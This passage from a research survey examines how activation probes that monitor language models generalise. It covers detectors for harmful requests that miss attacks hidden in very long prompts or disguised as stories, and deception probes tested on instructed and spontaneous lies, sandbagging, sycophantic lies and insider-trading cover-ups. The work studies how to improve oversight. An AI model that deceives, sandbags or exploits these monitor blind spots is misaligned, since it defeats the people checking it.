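The source of the ordinary traffic also changed between training and testing. The training prompts came from one Google product, while the test prompts came from another and were all about coding.

The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using only short prompts. The table shows how several probes handled long prompts.

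| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose a probe gives each of the 100 tokens in an attack request a score of 10, gives every other token −1, and raises the alarm when the average is above 0. With 100 other tokens in the prompt, the average is 4.5. With 900,000, it is −0.999, so the probe misses the attack even though it scores every token of the request correctly.

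An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this may not be enough. If each token of the request counts 150 times as much as any other token, the average in the short prompt rises to 9.9. In the long prompt it is still −0.82, because the 900,000 ordinary tokens outweigh the 100 tokens of the request.

The probe in the third row instead computes a weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. In this example, a run inside the request scores 10 however long the rest of the prompt is. But taking the maximum makes accidental high scores more likely in longer prompts, which is probably why the probe that picks out single tokens raised more false alarms.

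Adding more kinds of short prompt would not have revealed the problem, because averaging works well on all of them. Adding long prompts to the training data solved it (last row) but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of this length do not fit into the memory of the chips that train the probe. Changing how the probe combines its token scores gave similar accuracy on long prompts without the added expense.

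The new design helped more with some unfamiliar kinds of prompt than with others. It missed 2% of jailbroken requests, down from 70% with the linear probe, but it still missed 42% of requests disguised as stories, down from 48%. It also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short attacks, although both kinds were in its training data. The final training mixture contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain the difference.

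Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Their experiments support the claim about design better than the claim about data. They compared many designs trained on the same mixture, but did not report removing one kind of short prompt at a time to measure what each contributes.

Chulo and Joshi's probes read one token after a fixed suffix, so they do not average a signal away this way. But their training passages are all at most about four sentences long. It is unknown whether the last token would still reflect one moment of reconsidering in a ten-page document, and adding more varied everyday contexts would not test this.

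### Kinds of example and everyday contexts

More kinds of training example help most when a probe trained on one kind does badly on the others. This was true of instruction-following and of truth, where the TruthfulQA probe scored close to chance on the other kinds. For high stakes, a second kind added little to what the probe had learned from the first. To find out which case applies, a researcher can sort the training data into kinds, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest, preferably along with some text that the generator did not produce.

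The kinds of example in these experiments differ in many ways at once, so the results do not measure the effect of random contexts. Liu and colleagues' data sets differ in topic, format, length and source, and "false" means something different for a summary than for a quiz answer. Checkervarty's instruction sets differ in what the assistant does wrong. None of the experiments varied only the everyday setting, as Chulo and Joshi's twenty contexts do, or compared varying the setting with varying the writing style.

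Additional kinds of example may also help by showing the probe the concept in more forms, which corresponds to averaging over more of the shifts *a*(*c*). This may be the main benefit in Liu and colleagues' data and in the instruction data, rather than breaking a link between the setting and the label. Each of Liu and colleagues' data sets contains both correct and incorrect answers, so knowing the data set does not reveal the label. In the instruction data, the matched test conversations share a user message, and the detailed prompt requested both labels for each kind. Variety can still weaken accidental cues within each data set if those cues differ between data sets, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

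One of Checkervarty's smaller experiments came closer to changing only the setting. For each of six test sets, Claude Opus 5 wrote five prompts for the generator. One imitated the test set closely, and the others varied properties such as the subject area, the cues or the length of the conversation. With 590 examples, the best and worst of the five prompts differed by only 0.01 AUROC for one test set but by 0.23 for another, so details of the prompt can matter a great deal. But the five prompts differ in several respects, and the experiment trained a separate probe on each prompt's examples instead of mixing them.

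A direct test for cognitive actions would compare three training sets of equal size from the same generator. The first would draw contexts at random, the second would use a single context, and the third would link each action to a few contexts. The test passages would come from contexts absent from all three sets, and ideally from another author. Comparing the first set with the second would show whether seeing an action in many settings helps, and comparing it with the third would show how much damage a misleading link between action and context does.

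A researcher could answer part of this with Chulo and Joshi's existing passages, if someone recorded the context of each request. They could train a probe for *reconsidering* on the cooking passages and test it on the other 19 contexts. If *T* were 0.95, Checkervarty's rule would give *R* = 1 + 2 × 19 × 0.05 = 2.9, and training on one context would largely cover the others. If *T* were 0.80, *R* would be 8.6, and a probe would need examples from many more contexts.

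Chulo and Joshi probably have enough passages in either case. Checkervarty found half-gain sizes of 7 to 17 examples for a single kind, so even twenty contexts with nothing in common would need only about 140 to 340 examples, half of them positive, to reach half of the possible gain. Chulo and Joshi have 700 positives for each action. This estimate extends a rough rule from six kinds to twenty and from conversations to short narratives, but it suggests that they would gain more from new kinds of passage than from more passages of the same kind.

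## Transfer across writing styles and across kinds of deception

New passages can show the same behaviour as a probe's training data in a different style, for example when a narrator reconsiders a decision in a formal report instead of in everyday language. They can also show a different behaviour with the same name. Chulo and Joshi's definition of *reconsidering*, for example, covers both beliefs and decisions, and a language model may represent a changed belief quite differently from a changed decision. If a probe fails only on new styles, training it on more varied writing may fix the problem. If it fails on a different behaviour with the same name, there may be no single property for it to detect.

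Researchers have studied how well probes for deception transfer across writing styles and across kinds of deception, but they have not studied the same kinds of transfer in probes for cognitive actions. Deception is probably a broader category than most cognitive actions, so transfer between kinds of deception may be unusually hard.

### Honest and deceptive answers in eight styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They include Gemma-3-4B, the model that Chulo and Joshi studied. Kumar used three data sets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers:

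- factual lies, in which the model answers general-knowledge questions after an instruction either to be honest or to give a false answer
- roleplay, in which the model plays a character who has to deceive someone
- contradicted beliefs, in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe

The probes used the activation at the last token of each answer. On held-out answers from the same data set, the best probes had AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00 for every model size.

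Kumar then tested the factual probes on answers in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Each instruction had two parts, such as "Answer honestly. Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The average AUROC over the eight styles was 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for 4B, 0.61 for 12B and 0.49 for 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more closely, which changes the features the probe learned to use.

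Kumar tested whether more varied training would help by adding pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data for the 4B and 27B models' probes. The new probes averaged 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four styles. Kumar concludes that the weakness of the larger models' probes was "entirely a training-distribution artifact".

### How much the added styles contributed

The improvement at 27B from 0.49 to 0.98 combines two changes, one of which is the layer. Kumar used layer 27 in the first experiment, then selected the layer again for the second and used layer 34. The table compares average scores on the four styles that Kumar kept out of training.

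| Probe on the 27B model | Layer | AUROC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without added styles | 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained without added styles | 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained with four added styles | 34 | 0.983 |

The like-for-like gain from the added styles is therefore 0.062, about an eighth of the apparent improvement. It is still useful, because the probe ranks about 2% of honest-deceptive pairs wrongly, down from about 8%. Nearly all of the gain comes from sarcastic answers (0.793 to 0.932) and Shakespearean ones (0.902 to 0.999). The probe trained without added styles already scored 1.000 on childlike answers and 0.989 on slang.

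The largest model's apparent disadvantage also disappears in Kumar's second experiment, where even the probes without added styles scored 0.921 at 27B and 0.916 at 4B. Narrow training data therefore cannot fully explain the collapse at layer 27.

Something besides the layer may have changed between the experiments. The 4B probe trained without added styles averaged 0.78 on the same four styles in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second, although Kumar reports a new layer only for the 27B model. Kumar chose layer 34 during the augmented training, so that choice may also have depended on the added styles. If so, the added styles also helped the probe trained without them.

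Beyond the first 30% of layers, every layer of every model had an AUROC above 0.996 on the original factual answers. These scores give almost no reason to prefer one layer to another, so a researcher could not have known from them to avoid layer 27. A researcher who wants a probe that works in several styles needs to use passages in several styles both to train the probe and to choose its layer, and then test it on styles used for neither. The same precaution would make sense for Chulo and Joshi's probes, whose training passages are all in everyday language.

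### Lies that failed

The factual data set also provides evidence about what the probes detect, because the models often gave the right answer when told to lie. For example, when Kumar asked for a false answer about which mammal builds a lodge, Gemma-3-4B described the lodges of the North American beaver. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, and Kumar kept them in the data.

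The probes did not distinguish failed lies from successful ones. The AUROC against honest answers was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones with the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 with the 27B model. Kumar sorted the answers by checking whether they contained the reference answer, which sometimes produced errors, as when one answer about "World War II" counted as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". But the failed lies do contain the reference answer, and the probes still gave them high scores.

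The simplest explanation is that the probes detect the instruction to lie. The model processes the instruction before the answer, so the activation at the last token can carry information about the instruction. A baseline trained only on word frequencies had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, which suggests that vocabulary did little to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. Kumar reduced the influence of the instruction by excluding the first 30% of layers when choosing the best probe, but later layers can also carry information about the instruction.

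Alternatively, the model may represent an intention to deceive even when it then gives the right answer. Kumar thinks the probe is more likely to be detecting the instruction, but does not rule this possibility out. The style experiments cannot settle the question because every deceptive answer in them, whatever the style, followed the same instruction, "Deliberately give a false answer". A probe that had learned to detect this instruction in any style would also have done well.

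Tests on spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being instructed to, are more informative. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a reason to deceive in some scenarios and an explicit instruction in others. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at best 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The latter must therefore detect more than the presence of an instruction. But a probe trained on instructed answers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though it labelled almost every honest answer correctly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger failure. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers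 almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8B model and 2% from a 70B model.

Chulo and Joshi's labels also come from instructions, but their probes used only the finished passages, which may still contain traces of the request. A researcher could repeat Kumar's comparison by finding passages requested as examples of *reconsidering* in which nobody reconsiders anything. If these scored as highly as passages that do show it, the probe would be detecting how Gemma responds to the request rather than the cognitive action.

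### From one kind of deception to another

Kumar also trained probes on each data set and tested them on the other two. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay → factual lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
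| Roleplay → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → factual lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Transfer was poor overall and depended on which data set was used for training and which for testing. With the 4B model, the roleplay probe did fairly well on both other data sets, but neither of the other probes could detect deception in roleplay. The roleplay data may contain a wider range of behaviour.

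Kumar interprets these results as evidence that kinds of deception become more separate, or "disjoint", in larger models. But the average scores from the smallest model to the largest are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so they rise before they fall. Most of the final drop comes from two scores far below 0.5. Unrelated concepts should give scores close to 0.5, so in each of these cases the two data sets must share some property that goes with deception in one and with honesty in the other. Length could have this effect if lies were shorter than honest answers in one data set and longer in the other.

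Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found similar reversals in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with lies in which the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Logistic regression probes trained on other lies had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, whereas probes trained on lies of this kind reached about 0.95.

To check whether the choice of layer caused the poor transfer, Kumar retrained each 12B and 27B probe on its original data at the layer that worked best for the other data set. The average AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.663 for the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 for the 27B model. At 27B, a probe trained on contradicted beliefs still had an AUROC of only 0.298 on factual lies.

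This check has two weaknesses. Its starting averages, 0.711 and 0.602, should match the 0.575 and 0.418 in the transfer table, and Kumar does not explain the difference. Kumar also tried only one alternative layer for each pair of data sets, the one where a probe trained and tested on the second data set did best. As the style experiments showed, layers with almost the same score on familiar data can differ greatly on new data. Moustafa and colleagues found the same for different kinds of deception. On multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts, their logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.64 at a layer a fifth of the way through the model but 0.31 two-thirds of the way through. A layer that Kumar did not try might therefore have transferred better.

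### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

A researcher could train one probe to detect every kind of deception, or a different probe for each kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave Gemma-2-9B an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a short factual statement presented as its own answer, and trained a linear probe to detect which instruction came before. They paired each statement with both instructions in turn. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not easily rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

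Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Sixteen pairs described a particular kind of deception, such as evasion, exaggeration or a white lie. Seven were controls for behaviour such as joking, and the other 34 reworded the general contrast between honesty and deception. Natarajan and colleagues evaluated the probes on ten data sets in which the model wrote its own answers.

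| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| A standard pair about honesty and deception | 0.689 |
| The best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best specific kind of deception for each test set | 0.797 |

Using a single better probe on every test set improved performance by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each test set improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose among sixteen probes after seeing their results on each test set. To estimate how much of the gain was luck, they chose the best probe on a random half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The same probe was also best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the advantage is at least partly real.

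Choosing the probe whose name matches the kind of deception is less reliable. Natarajan and colleagues generated a separate test set for each of the sixteen kinds. The matching probe was among the best three in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance. It beat the standard probe in twelve. The sixteen probes also don't appear to detect sixteen separate concepts. The scores from six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85 across the test answers.

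The largest improvement was on a test set in which the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, and the best specific probe reached 0.697. In one example, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing and truthfully answered a question about faulty software. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to whether an answer is appropriate for the role, in which case it would flag an honest answer from a spokesperson whose job is to protect the company.

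Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with combinations of instructions, training statements, layers and tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in scores each choice explained. The instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7% and the training statements 2.5%. When they repeated the analysis with Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive, and that researchers should concentrate on defining the kind of deception they want to detect instead of collecting facts on many subjects.

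Every statement appeared with both instructions, so there was no misleading link for varied subjects to remove. The result is therefore not clear evidence against varying the everyday contexts in Chulo and Joshi's passages, which have a similar role to the subjects of the statements. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the training material was almost entirely short factual statements. The experiment does suggest that, once topics are balanced, the definition of the behaviour can matter far more than the choice of topics.

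### A small set of directions that transfers

A probe can fail on a new kind of deception because its training data contain nothing useful about it, or because training gives the wrong features too much weight. Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on 231 roleplay answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other kinds of deception. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or later has to confirm that it was legitimate. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on a test.

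Yoo and Skapars first found the principal components of the roleplay activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100, then searched for a small set that transferred well to a new kind of deception. At each step, they added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind. They used these labels only to choose components, and learned the components' weights from the roleplay data. They measured the final AUROC on examples that the search had not used.

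On average, the search selected 8 to 15 components. The table gives results for the two test sets on which the original probe did worst.

| Probe | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplay, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplay, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The roleplay data therefore contained nearly enough information to detect the other two kinds, but ordinary training did not find the right direction. If researchers can find a way to choose better features, they may be able to improve transfer without adding data.

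Choosing the components is difficult without labelled examples of the new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars tried the components that varied most and those with the most weight in the original roleplay probe, but neither choice worked for the two difficult test sets. They even tried the components with the most weight in a probe trained on the new kind of deception. This helped with trading reports, but the AUROC for sandbagging fell below 0.5. Apparently, a component that is useful for detecting sandbagging can make detection worse when its weight comes from the roleplay probe.

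Asking a language model to choose the components worked better. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the roleplay examples that scored highest and lowest, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received it twice, including one that separates denying or deflecting from giving details. These components raised the AUROC for trading reports to 0.881, an increase equal to 78% of the gain from choosing with labels. For sandbagging, they raised it only to 0.662, or 25% of the gain from choosing with labels.

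The search chose five of the components for more than one test set, but none for all three. The two insider-trading sets had no components in common, even though they involve the same scenario. This lack of overlap is only weak evidence that each kind of deception needs its own features, because several components can carry similar information. If they do, different combinations would work about equally well, and the search would choose between them on small differences in the score.

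### One concept or several

These failures may occur because narrow training data causes probes to miss a general representation of deception, or because no such representation exists. Some of the evidence researchers offer for the second explanation does not support it.

Kumar's linear probes, each of which uses a single direction, detected factual lies with an AUROC of at least 0.998. A probe that used only the first principal component reached 0.61 to 0.80 on the same data. Kumar claims that this second result rules out a single direction for deception, but it shows only that the direction along which activations vary most is not the best one for detecting lies.

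Kumar also looked for stronger-than-chance principal components in the differences between deceptive and honest activations, and found none. To estimate chance, Kumar reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences. If this means reversing whole vectors, as the results suggest, the test could hardly have found anything. Reversing a vector doesn't change its magnitude along any direction, so the comparison data keep all the structure that the test is meant to detect.

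Evidence for the first explanation can also be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. With Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all kinds together worked well on every one, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though probes trained on one kind often miss it.

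A probe can also achieve this by combining unrelated directions. Suppose one kind of lie shifts activations by 4 along one axis, another shifts them by 4 along a second axis, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on the first kind has an AUROC of 0.998 on that kind and 0.5 on the other. A mean-difference probe trained on equal numbers of both has the direction (2, 2) and an AUROC of 0.98 on each, although the two kinds have nothing in common. Its AUROC is 0.5 on a third kind that shifts activations along a third axis. Success on all the kinds in the training data therefore does not establish that they share a concept, and success on a kind left out of training is much better evidence.

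By that standard, there is some shared structure. Liu and colleagues' truth probes became much better at unseen tasks after training on many other tasks. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.82 for transfer between lies told in roleplay and lies told in a bluffing game. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes on 28 families of falsehoods and found that the probes could also detect sabotage by AI agents. This supports the view that earlier training data were too narrow, though the design of the probe may also have contributed. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that larger probes did better on unseen types of lie, but access to more of the model's layers did not always help. Moustafa and colleagues found that more complex probes improved on linear ones only in some cases.

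There is also good evidence for separate directions. Ying and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that worked for all or several kinds of statement, then trained new probes on one kind at a time. The new probes still worked on their own kind but were close to chance on the others. They therefore propose that general and specific directions coexist. A probe trained on one kind of lie learns a mixture of the two, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture.

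How well a probe transfers from one kind of deception to another can also depend on how developers trained the model, even if the probe's training data stays the same. For Llama-70B, probes trained on factual and other simple statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the additional training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards.

Sometimes the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. In another of Ying and colleagues' data sets, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label true ones as lies. A probe trained on this data set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned to detect truth, since the labels for truth are reversed in its training data. More varied training data cannot settle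 which of the two definitions of a lie a deception probe should follow.

Kumar's added training data helped the probe with writing styles it had not seen, although much less than the headline figures suggest. Training on more kinds of deception helps to the extent that the kinds overlap, but the probe may still fail to detect a new kind or give it reversed scores.

Leaving one kind out of the training data at a time could also show whether a cognitive action needs one probe or several. For *reconsidering*, the kinds could be changed beliefs, changed plans and changed feelings about a person, each with the same mix of contexts and styles. If a probe trained on any two kinds also worked on the third, a single probe for *reconsidering* would be reasonable. If it worked only on the kinds it was trained on, using a separate probe for each kind would more accurately reflect what each one detects.

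## Tests in which the misleading cue points the wrong way

When a probe fails on a new kind of text, it may be relying on any of several cues, and the failure does not show which. A researcher who suspects a particular cue can build a test set in which that cue appears with the wrong label. If the suspected cue for *analysing* is an academic setting, every passage with analysing is set in a kitchen and every passage without it at a university. A probe that detects only universities then scores every analysing passage below all the others, so its AUROC is 0.

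Test passages with random settings would expose this probe less clearly, because it would score 0.5, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. The choice of test also matters for probes that rely only partly on the setting. In the earlier worked example, the probe trained on linked contexts has an AUROC of 0.56 on passages with random settings, but 0.05 when the setting always points the wrong way.

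### Two labels that agree throughout training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that ambiguous training labels can make a truth probe give reversed scores on a model that lies. This reversal can be mistaken for evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

In the experiment, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The task is to tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets identical labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so positives for one are negatives for the other. For any such probe, on conversations with rivals,

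AUROC for the true bit = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer.

A probe that tracks the prescribed answer must therefore score below 0.5 as a truth probe, even if the activations still contain the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, truth probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, which means their ranking was almost completely reversed. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the true answer, though possibly only as a copy of what the prompt said. The second group of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating what was true from what the model said. Training on both kinds of conversation requires lies for which the true answer is known, and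 a researcher may not have these for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Probes trained on identical labels can follow different properties. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, trained under different system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation). Both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

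### Fifteen personas that deny facts

Deception probes often have the same problem. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), their standard training data still pair the same statements with an honest and a deceptive instruction, so a probe can tell the honest examples from the deceptive ones by the instruction.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of such cues in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They put 1,486 yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, a character who denies the relevant fact, for a total of 8,916 responses. Of the 15 personas, five come from the real world (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five from fiction (including a wizard from *Harry Potter*) and five from history (including a medieval physician). Asked whether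 the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant says it was real, and the conspiracy-theorist persona says the government filmed it in Hollywood.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if it fits the persona. This definition is debatable, but they chose it because users receive the same false information either way. An AI system wrote and refined most of the questions, another checked the answers, and the first author reviewed all of them by hand.

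In the original data, the system prompt reveals the label, because every true response follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a persona's. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, the shared-persona test, in which both responses follow the persona's prompt. For example, a conspiracy theorist says in one response that the moon landing was real and in the other that it was fake. The prompt no longer predicts the label, and the true response is the one that does not fit the persona.

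The paper tests eight earlier probes, one in two versions, and a new probe of its own. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last three columns are for tests in which a particular cue points the wrong way.

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
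| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

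Most of the earlier probes did well with the original prompts. With the shared persona, the first probe in the table fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Some of this drop might be because the model would not normally give the true response under the persona's prompt. To check, von Klinski and colleagues also put both responses after the assistant's prompt, where the false response is out of place. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better there than with the shared persona, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The responses are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from which of them fits the prompt.

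### Likelihood, belief and compliance

A response can fit its prompt in several ways, and von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of three possible cues.

The first misleading cue is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a response. With the original prompts, the true response was more likely in 83% of pairs. To reverse this, the test prompt contains a quiz in which only wrong answers earn a point and most of the answers so far are wrong. When the next question is whether 11 is prime, the model assigns nearly all the probability to "No". However, the prompt also states the correct answer, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the response matches it.

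The second cue is agreement with the persona's belief. In one example, the system prompt introduces Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true response, 42, contradicts Nora, while the false response agrees with her.

The third is compliance with an instruction. In one prompt, the task is to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true response is (13), which breaks the instruction, while the false response, [11], follows it. Other prompts require round brackets, so bracket shape alone should not reveal which response is true.

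On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test. The lowest score, 0.032, means the probe ranked a correctly formatted wrong answer as more truthful than a badly formatted right one in about 97% of pairs.

The exception scored 0.956, but this is not evidence that it detects truth. Its direction comes from the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Von Klinski and colleagues call it continuously inverted, although it also scored above 0.5 on two of the other four evaluations (0.655 with the shared persona and 0.643 for likelihood). Reversing its sign gives scores of 0.804 with the original prompts, 0.345 with the shared persona and 0.044 for compliance, which are much like those of the other probes.

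The compliance result is weaker on the other two models. Two of the nine earlier probes scored above 0.5 on Gemma 3, and five did on Gemma 4. A cue that misleads a probe on one model may therefore be harmless on another, even when the training examples are similar.

### Training on questions with a forced wrong answer

The new probe's training data includes simple true and false statements, with and without "not", like those used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues. The statements cover only the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. Von Klinski and colleagues added yes/no questions with a system prompt that calls for the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt is an instruction to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled as true and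 "No" as false.

In these questions, the true answer breaks the instruction. It is also very unlikely, since each of the three models assigned more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability to the wrong one. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would therefore make mistakes during training.

The new probe differs from the original truth probe in two other ways. It reads the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the response, instead of the last token of the statement, and its training statements are in chat format. Von Klinski and colleagues made the changes one at a time on Llama, so we can separate their effects.

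| Version of the probe | Shared persona | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Questions with forced wrong answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Third topic added | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Reading a different token accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement on the shared-persona test. The added questions account for most of the rest, reducing the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 11.5% to 2.5%. On the compliance test, the added questions account for nearly all of the improvement. A researcher who changed the token and looked only at the shared-persona score might conclude that the probe no longer had a serious problem.

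The added questions also introduced a new format, since the earlier training data contained only statements. Von Klinski and colleagues do not report adding the same questions without the misleading instruction, so some of the benefit may come from the format. The perfect compliance score is also less impressive because they designed the training data with this cue in mind. But the probe learned from instructions to say "Yes" or "No" and still succeeded when the test used rules about brackets instead.

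This training does not seem to have overcorrected by producing a probe that treats any broken instruction as a sign of truth. On Llama, the new probe scored 0.976 when the true response was out of place and 0.978 when the false one was.

The new probe still has weaknesses, and its lowest-scoring persona was fictional on all three models. On Gemma 3, it averaged 0.900 with the shared persona but scored only 0.693 for the *Harry Potter* wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that language models' training text describes these fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

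### Opposing a cue and varying it at random

Two topics were enough for the improvement because the added questions break the link between truth and compliance. Adding more topics at random would probably not have broken it, since a true answer can be the compliant one whether the question is about cities or chemistry. A larger data set does not solve the problem by itself either. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt had by far the largest data set, with 129,776 responses, but the lowest compliance score on Llama.

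The formula for the mean-difference probe shows how much opposing data such a probe needs. Suppose that a cue points the wrong way in a share *p* of the training examples and the right way in the rest. The cue's weight in the direction is then

(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

The weight is zero when *p* is one half, and when *p* is higher the probe learns the reverse of the original cue. Questions with forced wrong answers make up a third of the new probe's training data, so the weight could be as high as 1/3 if the true answer were the compliant one in all the other examples. In the two-axis example, this would give the direction (1, 1), and academic text without analysis would still score 3, while analysis in a kitchen would score 1. Logistic regression can reduce the weight further, because each opposing example that the probe gets wrong adds to its training error. The new probe used logistic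 regression, which may be why opposing examples in only a third of the data were enough.

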